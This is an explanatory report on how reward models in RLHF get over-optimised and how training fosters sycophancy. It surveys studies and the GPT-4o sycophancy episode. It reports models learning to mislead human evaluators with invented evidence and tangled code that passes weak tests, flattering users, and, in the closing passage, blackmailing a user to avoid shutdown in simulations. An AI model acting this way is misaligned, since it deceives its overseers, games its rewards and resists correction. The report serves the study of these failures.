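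A reward model can be right about most responses and still cause this, because training favours the responses with the highest scores, and those are often overrated. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0. A response with score s then has an expected true quality of

s × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of true quality and E is the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, a response that scores 4 is worth only 2 on average.

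*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that errors of this kind make a policy improve less than its score suggests, but never make it worse. A fall in quality must have another cause, most likely a problem with responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after extra words stop helping.

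### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracking true quality with human raters would take a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

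Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The average gold reward followed these formulas:

- Best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it.

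With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling gives a true reward of 0.75 with about 6 samples per prompt. The true reward peaks at 1 with about 150 samples and falls back to 0.75 with about 22,000. With about 24 million, it reaches 0, no better than the starting model, even though the proxy's score has kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

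The curve is an average over many prompts, and the scores for a single prompt can be erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a small proxy ranked highest out of 10 was "A sponge", which the proxy scored at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. Its top answer out of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Its top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it slightly higher than the sponge.

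Larger proxies had a smaller β, which makes the peak higher and moves it further from the starting model. In the invented example, halving β would move the peak from d = 2 to d = 4 and double its height. More comparisons also raised the peak, though α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but training on four times as many did. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same d.

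Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of data more closely. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence the developer allows. A developer should therefore let K grow only with log M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the ceiling by only about 41%. The measured peaks fitted this pattern closely, but a formula using log M without the square root fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses that the starting model had already written, and did not train a policy or use human labels.

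DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 paper on DPO and similar methods, used GPT-4's judgements in place of gold reward and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well.

### When training misleads the evaluators

In these experiments the gold model was right by definition, but human evaluators make mistakes, and a policy can learn to produce responses that cause them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers.

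In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program on their own test cases. The models had 7 billion parameters. Nobody told the evaluators whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

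Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences about chatbot responses. For the programming task, the reward was 1 if the program passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
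|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so it isolates how convincing the wrong outputs were. Evaluators judging the model trained with the task-specific reward did worse than chance.

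Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. After RLHF, the reading model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program had failed the evaluator's first test, even though it passed 58.3% of the full set.

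When Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate, and the rate at which evaluators approved wrong outputs rose far less. This suggests that the problem was probably the flawed rewards rather than reinforcement learning itself. Time pressure on the people who supplied the training data probably doesn't explain the result in the first row either, because they judged the arguments without a time limit.

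The programming result is weaker evidence about human feedback because the reward did not come from a model of human choices. Wen and colleagues designed it after a pilot in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward matched evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as they matched one another's, but it was given for passing easy tests, so a model trained on it would naturally learn to do that. With only ten evaluators, the rise in their error rate was barely statistically significant. The study covers two tasks and small models, and evaluators with more time or expertise might have done better.

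### What reward models overrate

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy apologised more and more until training collapsed. Such errors often come from stylistic features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, number of paragraphs, overlapping words, exclamation marks and bold text.

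In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five reward models, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. To test for length bias, they took school maths problems and compared wrong answers with correct ones of about 170 words, then with correct ones that a model had padded to almost 480. An older reward model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one.

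The reward models also favoured confident wording. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy at picking them over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. A policy trained on such a reward will learn to sound confident, which undermines the norm of admitting ignorance. The reward models also tended to favour answers that agreed with the user, which can lead to sycophancy.

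Some biases have a fairly simple fix. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations for hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct answers, and removed the resulting direction from the activations before the model computed its score. This reduced the bias against hedging, and similar corrections worked for length and the position of an answer in a list. Average accuracy on a general benchmark barely changed. The fix failed for the bias towards agreeing with the user, because removing the direction for agreement also made the reward models worse at recognising when the user was right.

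Removing one bias can also strengthen another. If a reward model no longer favours long answers but still favours confident ones, training will push the policy harder towards confident answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer (2026) prove that a successful fix and one that shifts the problem to another bias can look identical on a fixed set of responses, even to someone who knows the true reward. Telling them apart requires testing for several biases at once, on responses from a policy trained with the corrected reward. They surveyed 30 published fixes, and none came with enough reported evidence to tell the two apart. In the 2024 DPO study, a correction for length did not cure over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

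### How well do reward models do on tests?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts. In most categories, the reward model had to give its highest score to the one good response out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best model averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic responses and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". This model is also one of the five in which Fein and colleagues found biases.

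Reward models do less well when the right answer depends on the user. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored no higher than 76% in any subject area. Newer tests also target style directly. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a test with separate sections on features such as length, assertiveness, appeals to authority and sentiment. It also builds a second test from cases in which people preferred the shorter or plainer response.

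A high benchmark score is useful only if it predicts how well the reward model works in practice. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on an earlier version of the benchmark tended to produce worse results after RLHF. Scores on the new version had a correlation of 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling.

Accuracy scores were much less informative for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, and those that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good policies. Some reward models with high scores hardly helped because they were built from a different model than the policy. They also reported only the best version from each training run, so their results don't show how quickly a policy got worse after its peak. They conclude that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient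 for RLHF.

### Staying close to the starting model

The most common safeguard is the KL penalty. In the earlier antibiotics example, with a penalty weight of 1, the probability of the overrated reply with invented dosage advice rose to 5%. A weight of 2 would hold it to 0.8%, but would also cut the probability of the correct reply from 50% to 35%. A stronger penalty limits how much the policy learns from the reward model's good judgements as well as from its mistakes.

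Gao and colleagues found that penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point had no benefit beyond that of stopping the training early. At a given distance from the starting model, true reward was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

In theory, the penalty can also fail completely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider rewards with heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose a worthless reply scores 1,000 points, and the starting model writes it one time in a billion. Raising its probability to 1% adds 10 points to the average reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. If another worthless reply scores a million points and has a starting probability of one in a billion billion, raising that to one in 100,000 also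 adds 10 points, at a divergence of about 0.0003. With such errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while being no more useful than the starting model and, on average, almost identical to it.

If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 1,000 points is so rare that raising its probability to 1% would require a divergence of about 5,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed like this and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty keeps improving the results.

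They tested two open reward models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring strings found nothing that a policy could exploit without a large KL penalty. The proof shows that disastrous policies exist, but not that training would find them, and capping the reward rules them out. The independence assumption is harder to defend. If errors were light-tailed and independent, true reward should not have fallen in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but it did. The KL penalty alone therefore can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

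### Several reward models and fresh comparisons

Another safeguard is to train several reward models and distrust any response they disagree on. If one of three reward models gives the invented dosage advice 0 points and training uses the lowest score, the model gets no reward for writing it.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles of reward models using a gold model. In best-of-n sampling, taking the ensemble's lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement between its models eliminated over-optimisation. Averaging the scores was not enough when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With PPO, the ensemble reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it entirely.

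Training several large reward models takes a lot of compute, but *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three output layers did about as well as three separate models. No ensemble can correct a mistake that all its members share, though, and reward models trained on the same raters' choices will share many. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends limiting both how far the policy moves and the reward, since neither limit makes up for a failure of the other.

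Fresh comparisons deal with the cause more directly, because they show the reward model what the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each. The true reward should rise by

β × d × log k

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round of reinforcement learning peaks at a true reward of 1.36. Covering the same distance in four rounds would give 3.24. The paper doesn't test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Reflection's experience with Beam supports the general idea.

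This is consistent with the slow gains Aouad and colleagues found from additional data, because they collected all their comparisons before optimisation began. Comparisons collected during optimisation can target the responses that the current reward model overrates.

### Rubrics and human checks

Style should affect a rubric's score less because the rubric's questions are narrow, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect. For example, the best reward model on RewardBench 2 failed a third of the tests on precise instructions, many of which a short program could check perfectly.

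But a policy can also exploit a checklist. The programming reward in Wen and colleagues' study was in effect a rubric with two items, and the model learned to write wrong programs that passed simple tests. Reflection's automatic length checks had the same weakness. A rubric protects only the qualities it covers, and even a longer one depends on whoever judges the answers.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers not to rely on a high reward score, and to test the final system with new human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests. These checks would catch a model that apologises constantly. They may not catch one that has become better at arguing for wrong answers, because the people checking it can be fooled too. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activations, but their method did little better than guessing.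 A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

Researchers could detect the problem in that study because they knew the correct answers. A developer can check for false claims about antibiotics in the same way, by including questions that medical experts have already settled. No such answers exist for whether a correction was polite or how much a dying patient should be told, so the developer has to rely on human evaluators for those judgments and give them more than three minutes.

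## Does human feedback make models flatter their users?

A model is sycophantic if it confirms the antibiotics user's false belief, or if it corrects the user but backs down at the first objection. The usual explanation is that raters like hearing that they are right, so they favour agreeable responses, and training on their choices makes such responses more common. There is good evidence that this can happen, but recent measurements at each stage of training suggest that models pick up much of their sycophancy before they learn from any preferences.

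### Early tests

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published an influential test in 2022. In each question, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language research. The score is how often the model takes the user's side, so 50% is neutral. As Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, the study found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions, and that RLHF neither strengthened nor removed the tendency. Some papers have nevertheless cited the study as evidence that RLHF increases sycophancy.

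Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more varied requests. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. If a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

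These models are long out of date. All five had also learned from human feedback, so the tests included no comparison that could show feedback was the cause.

### What raters and reward models prefer

Sharma and colleagues therefore analyzed 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. They had GPT-4 describe each pair using 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model predicted the raters' choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed its chances by more than about 6 percentage points.

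"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested the reward model used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because the sycophantic replies were the most persuasive of 4,096 samples, while the corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but the sycophantic reply still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

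Optimizing for this reward had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. Best-of-n sampling from a different model, using the same reward model, made repeated mistakes less common. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversations they gave the reward model, it selected less sycophantic responses. The reward model could evidently distinguish some flattery from the truth, but it gave the difference too little weight by default.

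Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or the situation calls for some resistance. To account for this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid and score how strongly each response endorsed it. Their study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, covered three datasets: HH-RLHF, from which Sharma and colleagues drew their sample; Chatbot Arena, which collects public votes on responses by different models; and Community Alignment, which collects comparisons from five countries.

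| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred response less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak, partly because ties are so common, but a tie contains no information about whether raters like agreement. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Strong optimisation can turn a 59% preference into near certainty, as the earlier example of a 60/40 split showed.

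More reassuringly, the preference for agreeable responses was often strongest where the user was right. The exceptions varied by dataset. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters chose the more agreeable response 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment raters leaned slightly the other way. How much raters favor flattery therefore depends on who they are, what they are judging and what the developer asks them to do.

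### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes ChatGPT's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". If so, the model's behaviour depended on the balance between a reward that encouraged flattery and one that restrained it. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the contribution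 of the thumbs ratings remains uncertain.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial liked the model, but such a trial is poorly suited to finding a fault that users like. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. In its first note on the episode, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

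The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found one in tests of 14 models. Putting a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised agreement, even when the conversation came from a different person, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. The tests involved no training, so a model can become more sycophantic toward a particular user without new feedback.

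### When training amplifies agreement

The GPT-4o episode suggests that a reward can push a model either toward flattery or away from it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out which of these will happen. They write β for the inverse of the KL weight. With β as the weight itself, as in the earlier examples, their result is

change in agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / Z

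Here A is 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, r is the response's reward, and Z is the average of e^(r/β). The covariance measures whether A and e^(r/β) rise and fall together across the responses that the starting model would give. Because Z is always positive, sycophancy rises exactly when agreement and the exponentiated reward are positively correlated among those responses.

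Suppose the starting model agrees with the antibiotics user 30% of the time, and agreement earns 0.5 more reward than correction. The Bradley-Terry model would fit this gap if 62% of raters preferred agreement. With β = 1, training multiplies the initial 3-to-7 odds of agreement by e^0.5, or 1.65, and agreement rises to about 41%. With β = 0.25, it multiplies them by e², or 7.39, and agreement rises to about 76%. A model that initially agreed only 1% of the time would reach 1.6% with β = 1 and 6.9% with β = 0.25, because training multiplies much lower starting odds.

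The average reward doesn't always predict whether training will increase agreement, because the exponential gives the highest rewards extra weight. Suppose 30% of replies agree with the user and the rest correct them. Every correction receives a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing replies receive 0, while the tenth is persuasive enough to receive 5. Agreement then averages only 0.5, and with a very strong penalty, β = 10, training reduces its share of replies from 30% to 29%. With β = 1, its share rises to 71%, nearly all of it the persuasive kind. This is why Sharma and colleagues' experiment with the best of 4,096 sycophantic replies is worrying, even though ordinary sampling would rarely produce such replies.

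Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the raters' choices. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can directly teach the reward model to favour agreement. If the Bradley-Terry model fits those choices, the effect depends on the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing reply, which can differ from how often they choose it. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies win 60% of such comparisons, and the tenth, which contains dangerous advice, wins 1%. Agreeing replies win 54% overall, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so the average reward slightly favours correction. Counting how often raters choose flattery can therefore give the wrong answer about whether the reward favours it.

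They also conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the replies, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings and Chatbot Arena's votes both come from people judging replies to their own prompts. Chatbot Arena's votes favoured agreement with invalid moral claims far more than the other two datasets did. This fits the conjecture but doesn't test it, since the datasets differ in many other ways.

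### Testing the theory

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice, using factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies by telling the model to support the user and 64 by telling it to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the replies. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

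They next applied best-of-n sampling to a separate model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version with only supervised fine-tuning.

The replies that supported the user may also have been more confident or encouraging, and reward models give higher scores to both qualities. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for this. It is less of a concern for the best-of-n result, because the model wrote those replies without being told to agree with the user or correct them. The PPO result comes from a single pair of models.

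Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief:

λ = β log(m₁ / m₀), or 0 if this is negative

m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among the starting model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average among its other responses. In the first example, λ is 0.5, which cancels the advantage of agreement and leaves the model agreeing 30% of the time. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, this one is closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. It doesn't remove the sycophancy that was there at the start.

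The penalty is only a theoretical proposal so far. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with it, though they cite earlier research in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling. To use the penalty, a developer would need to know which beliefs are false and detect agreement reliably, including agreement by omission. A policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors, as it can with other learned rewards.

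Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing raters with written rules or AI oversight. But AI judges can introduce a bias toward agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on rubrics that emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised these values. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so mentioning a value in a rubric doesn't by itself cause flattery.

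### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Most studies of sycophancy test finished models and so cannot tell when it appeared. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three models whose developers had released versions from every major stage of training. The models went through pretraining, then SFT, then a form of DPO. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also had a final round of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Yang and colleagues ran three benchmarks:

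- *SycEval* disputes the model's answers to maths and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals, the last of which cite sources. The score is the rate of switching from a right answer to a wrong one.
- The opinion test is the one that Perez and colleagues introduced.
- *ELEPHANT* measures social sycophancy, such as validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct advice or accepting a doubtful premise. Its questions include Reddit posts by people whom other users judged to be in the wrong.

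The table gives the sycophancy scores in percent:

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
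| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine cases, the model's score after SFT was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of them, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest rise after SFT, 11.7 points on OLMo 3's opinion score, came from the final round of reinforcement learning, which did not use preferences.

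The 92% figure slightly understates the importance of preference training. A score of 50% on the opinion test is neutral, so the relevant measure is the excess above 50%, and Tülu 3's excess after SFT was about 83% of its later excess. Still, social sycophancy rose by 27 to 35 points between the base models and SFT, and all later changes were much smaller.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that distinguishes sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference data had about the same average score per example, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT data, and datasets about invented personas tended to score highly.

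This part of the argument is weaker because, in preference training, the average level of sycophancy in the data matters less than the difference between the two responses in each pair. In all three model families, preferred responses scored higher for sycophancy on average than rejected ones. A modest number of pairs in which the preferred response is more sycophantic could have a larger effect than their number suggests.

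### How far a claim pulls, and how firmly the model holds on

Counting changed answers also doesn't show why a model's answer stayed the same. The user's opinion may have hardly affected the model, or the model may have already given its answer a very high probability. In their October 2026 study, Yao and colleagues separated these explanations using 13 versions of open models from five lineages, most with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They inserted a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and read the model's probabilities for each letter.

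They define the gap as log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer), and the push as the amount by which the suggestion reduces that gap. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a base model assigns 60% probability to its own answer and 20% to the suggested one, a gap of 1.1, while its post-trained version assigns them 95% and 1%, a gap of 4.6. A push of 2 changes only the base model's answer. The post-trained model looks more resistant, although the suggestion reduced both gaps by the same amount.

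Post-training made the models much firmer, multiplying the typical lead of their first-choice answer over their second by between 2 and 20. It mostly didn't change which suggestions moved them more. For example, base models already gave a professor's claim more weight than one from a stranger described as usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons in each lineage and dataset, the released models agreed with their base models in 196 of 200 cases. Much of the suggestions' effect came from just mentioning a letter. A sentence saying that B was one of the options had between half and all the effect of a professor's endorsement.

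In conversation, however, the base models mostly kept their correct answers when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, even when comparing answers held equally firmly. Released models backed down on their firmest answers between 6% and 52% of the time. Replies that named another answer changed the models' answers more often. In response to such replies, most post-trained models switched almost as often on firmly held answers as on uncertain ones, which Yao and colleagues reasonably call compliance instead of a response to evidence. Qwen2.5 was an exception and usually kept its firmest answers.

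This backing down was already present after SFT in both lineages where they could check. In Tülu 3, it was highest after SFT, and DPO reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage. Yang and colleagues found the same contrast on *SycEval* between Tülu 3 and the newer OLMo 3, which makes it more likely that whether preference training increases or reduces backing down depends on the developers' recipes rather than chance.

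The two studies appear to disagree about base models, but *SycEval*, which found them highly sycophantic, used rebuttals that are far more forceful than a bare objection and can name a wrong answer. The base model for Tülu 3 gave in to 59% of these rebuttals. When Yao and colleagues named a wrong answer to the same model in conversation, it switched about half the time. Their method reads only a single letter, so it doesn't cover models that reason before they answer.

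### How far the findings conflict

Shapira and colleagues explain when preference training would increase sycophancy, while Yang and colleagues measured its effect on sycophancy in three small models. The theory doesn't predict that sycophancy will always rise. The public reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so training on them could lower sycophancy overall. Yang and colleagues' results are compatible with this, with four scores rising, four falling and one unchanged. SmolLM3 also had little room to rise on the opinion test, having reached 91.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Nobody has tested the theory on these three models by measuring the reward gap for each and checking whether it predicts the direction of each change.

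The remaining disagreement is about the main cause. For these three models, the evidence favours Yang and colleagues, because most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. It is much less clear that human feedback does not contribute to sycophancy. We can learn little about human preferences from OLMo 3's results, because about half of its preference data came from the shortcut that Blank and colleagues blamed for its sycophancy.

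Human preferences may also have influenced the models earlier, during SFT. Much of the SFT data came from commercial models that had already had preference training, and a model that imitates their answers can learn their flattery too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and, as a first check, scored a collection of human preferences. They found it less sycophantic than the models' own training data, but they couldn't examine the data behind the commercial models.

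Commercial models may be trained on different data from the three open models, and optimised more or less strongly. None of the three learned from ChatGPT users' live ratings, for example. Current evidence suggests that human feedback isn't necessary for sycophancy, but it can amplify it and probably did in the GPT-4o update. Correcting only the preference data would leave most of the sycophancy in models like these three.

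### What flattery does to users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 widely used models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did overall. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points. On 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of actions that involved deception, illegality or other harm.

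They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where most people had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported them or did not. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic version compared with the other:

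| Experiment | Participants | Feeling of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, varying the tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dilemma, varying the stated source | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

These outcomes did not change significantly when the reply had a warm, human-like tone or when participants were told it came from an AI or from a person. Changing the tone or labelling the chatbot is therefore unlikely to prevent the effect.

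The design compares supportive replies with critical ones, so some of the difference may come from the critical replies making people doubt themselves. This hardly matters to a developer choosing between the two kinds of reply. The experiments measured what people said they would do after a single interaction, and the effect on real apologies might be smaller.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers, who were judging replies to other people's misconceptions, had mostly preferred the truth. The difference may be due partly to the subject, since a factual error is easier to accept than blame for a quarrel. The difference also gives developers a reason to be careful with users' ratings of their own conversations, because a user who approves of a reply may have needed correcting.

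## Do norms learned in chat hold when the model acts on its own?

In a chat about antibiotics, a model can break a norm only by writing a bad reply, which the user can ignore. The same model works as an agent if a clinic gives it access to email and patient records and tells it to clear a backlog of prescription requests. An agent uses tools and takes many steps toward a goal that someone else set, often with nobody watching. When a patient with a cold asks for antibiotics, the model can still correct the patient politely, but it can also approve the request because that clears the backlog fastest, or edit the record so that the prescription looks justified.

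For a long time, developers collected most of their feedback on written replies, as with InstructGPT and Chatbot Arena. Judgements of replies don't directly show what a model should do when it acts on its own, such as when it handles a patient's record.

### Simulated workplaces

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), follows up their 2025 study of models from across the industry. In that study's simulations, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down and took harmful actions in scenarios involving corporate espionage and murder. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests.

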